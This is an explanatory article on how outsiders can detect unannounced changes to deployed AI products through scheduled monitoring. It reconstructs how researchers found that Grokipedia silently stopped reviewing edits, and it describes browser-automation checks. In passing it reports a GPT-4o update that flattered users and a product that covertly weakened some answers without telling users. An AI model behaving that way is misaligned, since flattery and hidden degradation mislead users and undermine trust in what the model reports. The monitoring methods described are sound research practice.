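# Detecting undisclosed changes to AI products through scheduled outside monitoring

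## What can change in a deployed AI product, and how outsiders can watch it

Most AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on their providers' computers, so providers can change them without users installing anything. These products change often after release, sometimes on purpose and sometimes through a bug, and providers do not always announce the changes to users. A *silent change* is an unannounced change in how a deployed product behaves. *Outside monitoring* is the practice of repeating the same tests on a schedule and comparing the results over time, so that people without inside access can catch such changes. It matters because published safety evaluations, programmers' habits, and other knowledge about a product are based on the version available at the time, and may be out of date after a silent change.

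### From a question to an answer

The model is one of several layers of software that produce the text a user sees, and a provider can change any of them separately.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it continues a text. Further training changes the weights, often without changing the model's name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

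Serving software and hardware run the model's weights. A provider can store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization) or move them to other chips, and either change can slightly alter the model's answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

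The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Wider testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Such edits can also happen without management's backing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system prompts into Grok, xAI's chatbot.

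Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it. They can block a request openly or trigger a less visible change in the answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the product deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. After protests, the company agreed to make the restriction visible. This filter was there from launch, but a provider could add a similar one later.

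Routing determines which model gets a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* reports that the company sent some requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 when automated checks flagged suspected hacking. At the time of writing, only a test version of one client displayed a notice when this happened. ChatGPT routed sensitive conversations message by message and would name the active model "when asked", as OpenAI's Nick Turley put it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a similar switch for Claude Opus 5, but one that comes with a notice and a label on the answer.

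Many products can also call tools, above all web search, and the provider can change how often they do so. Search Engine Journal reported that the firm Resoneo had found ChatGPT searching and citing less, and had linked the drop to a new default model. Changing the instructions can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of another OpenAI model, and the number of prompts on which it searched fell from 634 to 478 out of 1,000.

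Memory is whatever the product carries forward within a conversation or between conversations. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The model seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

Interface features are the controls around the conversation, such as file upload, the model menu, and the default settings. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium and explained why in a dialog in the product. Many users still reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Without the dialog, that impression would have been their only sign of the change.

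The last things that can change are background processes, which run even when no one is using the product. Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, had an automated queue that reviewed readers' corrections. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that the queue had stopped. The articles stayed online, so a casual reader had no reason to notice.

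### What counts as silent

Whether a company has announced a change is partly a matter of degree. OpenAI's release note for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, as given in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, mentions "optimizing when it saves memories" and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Readers would have learned that memory and tone had changed, but not how. The hosting company Together AI publicly announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, still calls the redirection silent, because a program that kept requesting the old model got the new one.

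In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define disclosure more strictly, counting an update as silent unless the provider publicly ties it to a specific named version and an effective date. A note as vague as OpenAI's would probably not meet this standard. The looser definition is good enough for someone deciding whether to raise an alarm, provided they read the release notes first.

An outage is a failure or slowdown that the provider is trying to fix. OpenAI's *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026) is a typical public notice, giving the time of the fix and the time of full recovery about two hours later. But if a feature breaks and stays broken without any notice, users are facing a silent change, whatever the company would call it internally.

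Two ordinary ways of releasing software make outside monitoring harder. In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a growing share of users until everyone has it. In an A/B test, different users get different versions at the same time so that the company can compare them; OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before it launches a model update. Both terms describe only how a version reaches people, so a staged release can also be a silent change if nobody tells users about it. An outsider with one account cannot tell these cases apart. If two accounts get different answers on the same morning, the difference may come from an A/B test and not be evidence that the product has changed since last week. Anthropic's three Claude Code changes each reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and the company wrote that the combined effect looked like broad,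 inconsistent degradation.

Answers can also change when nobody has changed the product. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) tracked for 90 days which web pages ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited. Within a two-week window, 63 to 67 percent of the variation in citations among pages of the same website was repeatable. Between windows ten weeks apart, the shared variation was only 14 percent for ChatGPT, 29 percent for Gemini and zero for Perplexity. These products write new searches for every answer, and the results change as the web does. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the sources changed would therefore raise alarms constantly.

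### Three places to watch from

Public pages take the least effort to monitor. They include release notes, status pages, help articles, safety documents and, for a few products, a running log of what the system has done. Web archives keep dated copies of many of these pages, so outsiders can also check earlier versions. Abraham and Bucknall used archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier to reconstruct companies' past documentation. However, companies mostly write these pages themselves, and they may not point out the changes that matter for safety. Eight of the nine model providers in the sample kept public release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them.

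The API is the programming interface through which software sends requests to a model. An outsider using it controls the exact input and many of the settings, and short requests cost so little that frequent checks are affordable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider at one API address) over more than four months. Tests through the API are well suited to catching changes in weights and serving software, but they miss whatever the provider adds only in its own app. For example, Anthropic found that the Claude Code changes of spring 2026 had not affected the API, so someone testing only the API from early March to 20 April would have recorded a stable product while users of the app complained.

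The web interface is the website or app that ordinary users open, often after logging in. Every layer operates there, and it is the only one of the three places where an outsider can run a feature check, which tests whether a function works from start to finish. API results can't substitute for results from the web interface. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found that answers and refusals differed between ChatGPT's website and the API. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that the API only partly reproduced the sources that logged-in sessions returned.

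Monitoring a product through its interface with an automated browser is slow, and a redesigned page can break the script. The outsider also sees only the finished answer and cannot tell which layer altered it. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version of its model its chatbot is running at a given time. Results can also depend on the account. OpenAI's checks for hacking in Codex at first applied to whole accounts, so a monitor whose probes looked suspicious could have been switched to an older model than other users had.

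### The monitoring loop

The procedure is much the same in each place. The monitor, meaning the person or program doing the testing, repeats a probe, which is one fixed input or action. If the wording changed along with the product, nobody could tell which change had altered the answer. The monitor runs the probe on a schedule, hourly for a cheap API request or perhaps weekly for a long list of political questions. It stores each full result with its date and compares it with the baseline, the record of earlier behaviour. A large enough difference sets off an alarm, which someone then investigates by repeating the probe, trying a second account, reading the release notes and asking the company.

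Leshin and colleagues automated most of this. Their Stability Monitor sends an endpoint 800 very short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts, and treats the collected answers as a fingerprint of its behaviour. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the baseline. When the evidence of a difference accumulated over successive runs passes a set threshold, the system logs a change event and adopts the newest fingerprint as the baseline. They built it because the usual health checks don't detect drift in the answers of an endpoint that is still up and fast.

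Stability Monitor compares each new run with the same baseline fingerprint until it raises an alarm. A monitor that compared each run only with the previous one could miss a product that changed a little every day, because each day's change would be too small to detect. In a laboratory test, Stability Monitor needed 18 fingerprints to detect a slight change to the setting that controls how random the answers are. It detected every other change in the test on the first fingerprint after it was made.

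### Why one audit is not enough

An audit is a test of a system from outside, usually done once or at a few chosen times. Audits have produced much of what the public knows about AI products, and Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has carried out many. But in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that audits are no longer enough, and they focus on politics. In a March 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans reported using AI to get news at least occasionally. An AI product's answer about who may vote in a primary could differ from its answer a week earlier. Metaxa and Engler give four reasons why audits fall short, with the mnemonic DEEP.

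Chatbots are *dynamic* because their answers vary at random, the databases and websites they consult change, and companies may adjust models or system prompts without saying so. They are *ephemeral*, since many answers disappear when the user closes the page. They are *embedded* in larger systems of filters and other software, so two services advertising the same model can behave differently. They are also increasingly *personalized*. ChatGPT gained a memory of its users in 2024 and most of its competitors followed, so two people may now get different answers to the same question.

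The case for continuous monitoring rests mostly on two of the four, unannounced change and ephemerality, and they are probably enough. Metaxa and Engler's own weekly project, AI Watchman, has detected what look like sudden rises in refusals on particular topics. One of these was gone a week later, and an annual audit would very likely have missed it. Random variation is a reason to ask the same question many times on one day (Metaxa and Engler suggest fifteen to twenty-five repeats), which a single audit can do. Embedding and personalization are reasons to test the real product from several accounts, which a single audit can also do with more effort. They justify repeated audits only because filters and memory features keep changing.

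As they concede, this adds a lot of work, because the repeats multiply across topics, languages and products. Personalization is also a problem that no schedule solves, because a monitor's test account has no history and most users' accounts do.

Ephemerality is the hardest of the four to get around. A chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. The product then generates it from the weights, system prompt, filters, search results and stored memories of that moment, with some randomness. To find out in December what it would have answered in June, a researcher would need all of those as they stood in June. Some companies keep old model versions available through the API, but outsiders normally cannot get the system prompt, filters or search results from June.

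Users' saved conversations fill part of the gap. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 donated conversations from 613 people, enough to show that four chatbots were searching the web increasingly often. But people ask different things on different platforms, so to compare the products the researchers had to put a fixed set of 1,000 prompts to the models themselves. Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of Claude Code, which InfoQ (2026) describes, used 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching first towards editing first. She could make that comparison because files from before the shift still existed. Someone who starts saving answers only after becoming suspicious has no earlier ones to compare them with. Public pages are the main exception, because web archives already hold earlier copies of many of them.

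## A reconstructed case: Grokipedia stops reviewing edits

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 machine-written articles, and by the summer of 2026 the site had more than 6 million. Elon Musk, who runs the company, presented it as an answer to what he regards as the bias of Wikipedia's human editors. The company's model, Grok, writes the articles and also rules on proposed changes to them. Around 24 April 2026 it stopped doing so, and xAI made no announcement. The first systematic account appeared on 5 August, when DiResta and Robertson published their investigation in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security. They had not been monitoring the site on a schedule. They worked out what had happened afterwards, from the site's logs, other people's saved copies and one small test of their own.

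### How the queue was supposed to work

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. As *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* explained in December 2025, a reader highlights some text, clicks a "Suggest Edit" button and fills in a form summarizing the change. The reader can also add new wording and sources. Grok then reviews the suggestion, whose status changes from "in review" to "approved" or "rejected", and finally to "implemented" if it succeeds. In December the site showed the total number of approved edits, then 22,319, but readers could not see what those edits were. By the following summer each article had a public log of its suggestions and their outcomes.

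Most of what outsiders know about the queue while it was working comes from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Its researchers copied a live feed of edits that the site then offered, covering October 2025 to January 2026. Their report, CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok, which reviewed the suggested edits, had also become their main source, submitting more than three-quarters of them. It accepted 70 percent of people's suggestions and two-thirds of its own. In one case it proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's page that she had refused a Fox News interview, then rejected the proposal as too minor.

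DiResta and Robertson also report from the same data that the median suggestion received a decision in roughly three minutes. The median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took, but it is a usable baseline. When DiResta noticed suggestions that had been in review for more than six weeks, they had already waited about 20,000 times the median.

### Narrowing down the explanation

DiResta had followed Grokipedia since its launch, partly because one of its early articles was DiResta's biography. In *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, a podcast interview by Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026), DiResta called the biography "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane" and described trying to get a false claim about 22 million tweets removed. At that time, Grokipedia answered within three to five minutes.

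The stuck suggestions that DiResta noticed first were on controversial pages, so Grok might simply have been steering clear of sensitive topics. To test this, DiResta opened an account and submitted a dull, well-documented fact: SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had sold shares to the public for the first time. The suggestion stayed in review. Other users had asked for the same update, some of them on the day after the share offering of 12 June, and their requests were waiting too. On 6 August the page still described the offering as a future event, according to Gil (2026), in *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?*

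If the queue held back only controversial changes, this edit should have gone through. But it changed only one fact on a page about another of Musk's companies, which xAI could conceivably have treated as a special case, so the researchers needed evidence from many more pages.

They next looked at the most popular articles, reasoning that if Grok was still handling any suggestions, it would be handling them there. Grokipedia does not publish a ranking of its articles, though its API returns the view count of any single page. Robertson, who has long experience of auditing search engines, got around this by using the search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain the word typed. (Typing "The" brings up The Beatles and Alexander the Great.) Robertson split the titles of the 5.9 million pages in the site map into words and ran the 10,000 most common through the search box.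 After removing duplicates, the researchers had more than 300,000 pages, weighted towards popular ones.

Reviews had stopped on popular pages as well. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day users submitted them, but had not decided on any submitted since. The biggest political articles, on both major American parties, showed the same pattern, as did the article on a second-division football club. These results made neglect of minor pages an unlikely explanation and were stronger evidence against the sensitive-topics theory than the SpaceX test had been.

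About one in nine of the sampled pages, 34,519 in all, had at least one suggestion in its log. These pages held 225,496 suggestions, and the researchers found no approval or rejection dated within the previous three months. Weekly decisions fell to almost none after 25 April. People kept sending in suggestions, though fewer than before, at an average of 216 a week, or roughly 3,200 over the 103 days between the stop and publication. Grok would have decided nearly all of these within the day at its old pace, and even a slower review process would have decided some of them.

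The total backlog is harder to interpret. DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 suggestions in review, about 9,800 more than would have arrived since April at that rate. Some of the extra suggestions may date from the last days before reviews stopped, and the site's software may have put older ones back into review. Grok may also have always left a few suggestions undecided. The 9,800 would be about 4 percent of everything in the dataset, a small enough share to go unnoticed while reviews were still running.

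Spam was another possible cause, since the logs contain vandalism and attempts to slant political articles. If junk had flooded the queue, xAI might have shut it off, or the software might have failed. The researchers respond that 97 percent of submissions were tagged as factual updates, but that is weak evidence by itself, because the tag describes the kind of change requested and a vandal's false claim could carry it too. Two other observations are stronger evidence against spam. Before the stop, Grok had been approving or implementing 76.5 percent of the factual suggestions, which is unlikely if the queue was full of junk. The number of submissions also fell after April. Even if a flood had caused the stop, it would not explain why the queue stayed shut with 216 suggestions a week coming in.

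All of this evidence came from Grokipedia's own display of its queue, which might have frozen while Grok kept revising articles. To check, DiResta used the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to compare copies of about 480 Grokipedia pages from before and after 24 April. The body text had not changed on any of them. If Grok had still been revising even one page in a hundred, the chance of finding no revised pages in a random sample of that size would have been less than 1 percent. The sample was not random, but an archive tends to hold more copies of well-known pages, which are also the most likely to need updating, so the bias probably makes the result more convincing. The main weakness of the comparison is that each pair of copies covers only the time between them, so copies of a page from March and May cannot show whether it changed in July. Before publication, DiResta also described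 the method to the archive's staff and asked whether they saw anything different, and they did not.

The Wayback comparison was the only check that did not rely on xAI's account of its own decisions, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. DiResta also had a practical reason for wanting that redundancy: "Elon sues people."

None of the checks could establish why the reviewing had stopped. DiResta and Robertson left open whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project, and an unrepaired fault would have looked the same from outside. The logs show that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", which had submitted 57.8 percent of all the suggestions in the dataset, stopped submitting in stages between March and mid-April, while Grok continued to review people's suggestions. That sequence fits a planned wind-down or a series of separate faults in an unmaintained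 system, but not a single sudden crash.

### Why the site's own log is weak evidence

The researchers found a second undisclosed change while comparing the Tow Center's saved data with the live site. Many suggestions that Tow had recorded as accepted now appeared as rejected.

The cause seems to have been a rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on 14 March. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the exact passage the reader highlighted. Once the rewrite altered those passages, the software could no longer match old suggestions to the text and changed their status to "rejected" with the error message "Highlighted section not found". In several cases the correction was still in the article. Tow's archive shows ten approved suggestions from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live log in the summer listed nine of the ten as rejected, although the article appeared to include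 the suggested changes.

Someone who read only the live log would have concluded that Grok had rejected nine of those ten corrections, and would have had no reason to doubt it. Any acceptance rate calculated from the log after March is suspect for the same reason, probably including the 76.5 percent for factual suggestions. If anything, that figure is too low, so the argument against spam still holds.

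The relabelling may well have been an accident, but that makes little difference to an outside monitor. If the provider can overwrite a record, the record shows only what the provider's software now reports about the past. The provider can also withdraw the record. The live feed Tow had used to build its dataset was working on 12 January, when the Wayback Machine saved a copy with a running count of approved edits. The copy from 5 March is an error page. Without the feed, nobody could have extended Tow's dataset in the same way, and anyone starting in March would have had to collect the logs page by page.

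The company being studied does not write web archives, so researchers can use them to check its log, but the archives hold copies only from the dates when a person or program happened to save the page. The two captures of the feed narrow its disappearance to a 52-day window, while the log, despite its faults, dated the end of reviewing to within a day or so. DiResta and Robertson needed both sources, and they also checked the log against people's memories where they could. In mid-June, one frequent contributor had complained that the queue had been stuck for more than 50 days, which independently points to late April.

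The Tow dataset had both advantages because its researchers had copied the provider's detailed record while it was still intact and kept the copy where xAI could not alter it. They were studying who edits Grokipedia and had not planned to catch a relabelling, but their files became the baseline for detecting one.

### Earlier complaints and the restart

The people who used the queue noticed within weeks, though Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) is right about the general public. They wrote on Reddit and X that suggestions were piling up in review, that the feed of edits had gone from the home page and that the project looked abandoned. Some of them had a lot of work at stake. Thirteen contributors made 42.6 percent of all the suggestions from people, nearly 40,000, and the most active one had submitted more than 8,000 corrections.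 The contributor who complained in June also wrote on X that someone who seemed to be on the xAI team had acknowledged the problem but had no update.

There was a warning long before August, but it had little effect. DiResta searched for such posts and found only a handful, none backed by a systematic check. A single user whose suggestion is stuck can't tell whether all reviews have stopped, the queue is slow, or that particular correction is being held back. Confirming the problem took a comparison across thousands of pages.

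Ordinary readers had even less to go on. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia received 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Ahrefs, which makes search-marketing tools, had counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of other AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Those systems could keep repeating an April version of events to people who had never opened Grokipedia. Anyone whose biography contained an error could still fill in the correction form, but no one would act on it.

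xAI never explained the stop to the researchers. DiResta did not ask for comment before publication, because the company had answered the last three emails with poop emojis, as DiResta recounted to Klonick and colleagues. That is understandable, but it left out a cheap check that might have settled the cause. The Verge did ask, and got no response, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. The nearest thing to a confirmation came from Grok itself, which told a user on X that the site had accepted no edits since April while the model was being reworked. DiResta suspected that Grok had picked this up from the Lawfare article. A chatbot that searches the web can easily repeat a researcher's claim back as if it were news from the company, and a monitor shouldn't count such an answer as a second source.

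Reviewing resumed about five months after it had stopped. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report of 30 September, said that Grok was again checking some articles and processing users' suggestions. Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, written for a Russian business site, reported that the rechecked pages included those on Barack Obama and Musk. A day later, *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, connected the return of editing with the new Grokipedia 0.3, which had a new logo and a redesigned page for live edits.

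The new version makes a planned pause more plausible than it looked in August, but xAI could also have revived a neglected project after the bad publicity. Repeating the August count on the same 34,519 pages would show how much of the backlog Grok has since reviewed and whether the old decisions are still mislabeled.

### What one test suggestion a day would have caught

Publication came 103 days after Grokipedia stopped reviewing edits. Someone could instead have been submitting one harmless edit suggestion a day since the winter, with an alarm for any that went 24 hours without a decision. The median decision time was three minutes, so 24 hours is a generous allowance.

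The delay then depends on when in the daily cycle the queue stops. If it stops just before the day's suggestion goes in, that suggestion gets no answer and the alarm sounds 24 hours later. If it stops just after Grok has answered, almost a full day passes before the next suggestion, and the alarm sounds 24 hours after that. The delay is between one and two days, or a day and a half on average. If the queue stopped late on 24 April, the alarm would have sounded by the evening of 26 April, about 100 days before the article.

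If Grok did normally leave about 4 percent of suggestions undecided, this alarm would also go off falsely roughly every three weeks. Waiting for two undecided suggestions in a row would prevent most of those false alarms and add one day to the delay.

This comparison overstates the monitor's advantage, because the 103 days include the time DiResta and Robertson spent sampling pages, comparing archives and writing. An alarm on 26 April would have shown only that one suggestion from one account had received no answer, and most of that work would still have lain ahead. It is fairer to compare the alarm with the moment the researchers first became suspicious. Given how long the suggestions they saw had been waiting, that was at least six weeks after the stop, so the alarm would still have come more than a month earlier. It would also have made the investigation easier, because someone alerted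 in April could have begun saving pages and logs immediately.

Daily test suggestions would have added little work for the site. Seven a week is about 3 percent of the 216 that people were still sending each week after the stop, and each takes one review by Grok. Choosing what to suggest is the harder problem. The monitor needs new content each day, because once Grok has approved a correction there is nothing left to correct. False or meaningless suggestions would be easy to produce, but Grok might approve some of them and put errors into a reference work that other AI systems cite. True corrections avoid that harm and are unlikely to run out in an encyclopedia of 6 million machine-written articles, but someone has to find and check one each day. Whether the site's terms allow test submissions is a separate legal question.

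A monitor could also work without submitting anything, by reading the public logs of, say, a hundred busy articles once a day and raising an alarm if none of them showed a decision from the past day. The page on ChatGPT alone recorded 12 approvals on 24 April, so a day without any decisions across a hundred such pages would have stood out. This method adds a hundred page views a day to the site's traffic and puts no test content into it. But it relies entirely on xAI's log, and a similar monitor that read the live feed would have lost its source by early March. Reading the logs and submitting test suggestions would be better than reading the logs alone, since each test gives the monitor its own record of the submission time, the text and the answer.

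Either design would have missed much of what went wrong at Grokipedia that spring. The daily suggestion comes from a human account, so it would have kept getting prompt answers while Grok's own suggestions, the majority of the total, stopped between March and mid-April. It would also have shown no change at the rewrite of 14 March. To catch the relabelling, the monitor would have had to compare the current status of its old suggestions with the status it had saved, which takes little effort but is easy to leave out of the plan. An approval doesn't guarantee that the text has changed, so a careful monitor would open the article as well. And if Grok had begun refusing corrections on only one political topic, a suggestion about a football club's new stadium would still have been approved.

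This reconstruction also relies on hindsight. In April nobody knew that the correction queue was about to stop. A monitor would have had to choose it in advance from all the functions of all the AI products on the market, and keep submitting corrections through months when Grok answered every one in a few minutes.

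## Checks that log in and use the product

Grokipedia's correction queue would have been easy to monitor, because it takes a suggestion and returns a decision. Chatbots have many more functions, most of which require a login. A monitor can check these on a schedule with browser automation, software that opens pages, types and clicks in a real browser as a person would.

Two studies describe such software in enough detail to copy. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to the websites and the APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what five AI products remember about their users and whether users can delete those memories. Both were audits with a fixed end date, but each repeated the same few actions thousands of times, and a long-running monitor mostly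 has to do the same.

### Building the check

A monitor first has to choose which accounts to use. Features, usage limits and even models can differ between subscription plans, so a result applies only to the plan it came from. Wang and colleagues used five accounts on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan and three each on Claude Pro and Google AI Pro. All accounts at one provider had the same visible settings, and the researchers sent everything from one network. Jarin and colleagues used free accounts. A monitor should save the plan's name with every result, because otherwise a lapsed subscription will look as if the company removed a feature.

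Using more than one account per product is worthwhile, because a tester with only one can't tell whether its results are unusual. As a side check, Wang and colleagues ran the same 200 questions about social stereotypes from three accounts at each provider. On Claude and Gemini, the accounts' accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point. On ChatGPT, two accounts scored about 94 percent and the third scored 91. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as the average gap the study found between websites and APIs.

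In both studies a person logged in by hand. Wang and colleagues' program opened a browser window for each account, waited for the operator to log in, and then confirmed that the chat box was available. Jarin and colleagues, whom sites had locked out during earlier attempts, allowed 2,000 seconds (about half an hour) for logging in, which included solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and entering two-factor codes. After the login, their script ran unattended by reusing the saved session cookies, data that lets a site recognize a logged-in browser.

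A browser profile stores cookies and other site data. Wang and colleagues created a new Chrome profile for every session in a trial and kept it only for that run, so nothing stored in the browser could carry over into the next trial. A daily monitor can't easily copy this, because a person has to log in again for each new profile. A reasonable compromise is to keep the profile for as long as the login lasts and start each probe in a new conversation. Wang and colleagues' script also selected the model again before every prompt, in case the menu had changed.

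The main text of their paper describes a new conversation for every question, but an appendix describes the 200 stereotype questions running one after another with the conversation history building up. This inconsistency matters to anyone copying the design, though the shared history probably had little effect on the results. When they reran those questions with a separate conversation for each, Claude Haiku's accuracy was 83.1 percent instead of 84.0, and ChatGPT's was 93.7 instead of 93.9.

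Next, the script opens the feature and enters the probe. Typing is safer than pasting, since one of the sites turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, which would have changed the test. Replika, a companion chatbot, rejects text that a program inserts directly, so Jarin and colleagues' script typed one character at a time. After sending, their script checked that the new message appeared in the page's live structure before recording anything. Without that check, a click on a button that didn't work would look the same as a product that failed to answer.

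Chatbots show their answers word by word, so a script that reads the page too early saves only part of an answer. Jarin and colleagues read Gemini's text up to five times, stopping when two readings in a row matched. A long pause could produce two matching readings before the answer was complete. Wang and colleagues checked the page twice a second and accepted an answer only when two separate signs on the page indicated that it was complete. The stop button disappearing and a copy button appearing would be one such pair. If no answer had appeared after 90 seconds, the script refreshed the page once. If the answer was still unfinished after 600 seconds, the script resent the prompt in a new conversation.

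The last step is storage. Wang and colleagues saved the complete page as the browser displayed it and extracted the text afterwards. This is better than saving only the text because a mistake in the extraction can be corrected for every page already collected. They filed each page by model, question and run, never overwrote one, and kept a log of timeouts and retries. Screenshots are also useful because they show things that are hard to find in a page's code, such as a greyed-out button or a warning banner. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) tested chatbots' websites by hand and archived screenshots for this purpose.

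Every file needs a timestamp, but the hour of the check seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues analyzed 50,173 timestamped answers and found that the hour of collection explained at most 0.11 percent of the variation in correctness on a given question.

### A worked example: image editing

The design below tests whether a chatbot can still edit pictures. It is hypothetical, since Wang and colleagues used no attachments, but it follows their rules for handling failures.

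The test picture shows a red circle and a black square on a white background, and every check uses the same file. The script uploads it to the chatbot with an instruction to make the circle blue and change nothing else. Because the colours are flat, a short program can check the result, and content rules are unlikely to forbid recolouring a circle.

The check passes if, within ten minutes, the chatbot replies with a picture in which the circle is mostly blue and the black square is still there. A stricter rule would reject some acceptable edits, because image models often redraw the whole picture, and the circle may move slightly or change size. Before monitoring starts, someone should run the probe perhaps twenty times, look at the pictures, and set the thresholds so that every acceptable edit passes.

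A failed check can mean several different things, and the script should record which one it met.

| Outcome | What the saved page contains | What the monitor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Button missing | A working chat box but no upload or editing control | Looks at the screenshot, searches the menus, tries a second account on the same plan |
| Request refused | A finished reply that declines, with no picture | Keeps it as a result and does not retry |
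| Error | A fault notice from the site, or no finished reply in ten minutes | Retries a fixed number of times and logs each attempt |
| Image returned unchanged | A picture in the reply, with the circle still red | Compares it with the original at the same size |
| Allowance used up | A notice that the account has reached its limit | Records it separately and tries again after the reset |

Refusals and errors need different treatment because retrying a refusal can hide a real change. If the chatbot has begun to decline four requests in five, a script that keeps asking until it gets a picture will report a pass every day. Wang and colleagues recorded refusals as answers and retried only technical failures. Some replies are ambiguous, such as "I can't edit images right now", which reads like a refusal but may describe an outage. The monitor should save the wording of these replies so that a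 person can classify them.

To recognize an unchanged picture, the program also has to scale the original and the returned image to the same size and compare their colours. Sites often compress or resize images, which changes the file even if the picture looks identical. The program must take the returned image only from the chatbot's reply, because the page also displays the user's upload, and a script that picked that up by mistake would report an unchanged image every day.

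The most important safeguard is a control action, which tests whether the script itself still works. Just before the edit, in the same session, the script sends a text question with one right answer, such as the sum of 17 and 25. If the stored reply contains 42, the login, the chat box, the send button, the wait for a reply and the storage all worked. If it doesn't, the day's result is void and does not count as a failure of image editing.

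The arithmetic control doesn't use the upload button, so the script runs a second control that uploads the same drawing and asks what colour the circle is. If the chatbot answers "red" but cannot turn the circle blue, the fault is in the editing. If both picture tasks fail but the arithmetic works, the upload is more likely to be at fault. The program that judges the pictures also needs a control, and two stored examples, one correctly edited and one unchanged, are enough.

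Scarso and colleagues used the same principle when they asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a disputed claim from 0 to 100. They always included a statement of basic evolutionary science and a long-refuted claim as well. In every round of testing, every model gave the basic statement an average score of at least 95 and the refuted claim an average of at most 5. When a model's score for the disputed claim jumped, they could therefore rule out a general loss of scientific competence.

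When the script can't find a button, no control can show whether the button was removed or the page was redesigned. The script finds buttons by their labels or their position in the page's code, and either change can make that search fail, so a person has to look at the screenshot. Even if the button is gone, the feature may only have moved to a more expensive plan, which a second account on that plan would reveal.

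A probe that asks for a harmless drawing, such as the red circle, would also miss a new rule about pictures of people. Companies do restrict image editing on purpose, as xAI did with Grok in January 2026. A second probe could upload a photograph of the researcher and ask for a jacket in a different colour. How many failures justify an alarm is a separate, statistical question.

### What goes wrong over months

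Page redesigns are the most predictable problem, because each site needs its own code for finding the chat box, the model menu and the end of an answer. Wang and colleagues wrote six such programs for three providers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, released a similar tool called SycoUI, with a separate adapter for each site, so that a redesign of one chatbot need not stop the tests of the others. It stores each answer as soon as it is complete and can resume after an interruption. These features reduce the data a monitor loses but don't prevent gaps. If a redesign breaks the code on Monday and nobody repairs it until Thursday, the missed results cannot be collected afterward.

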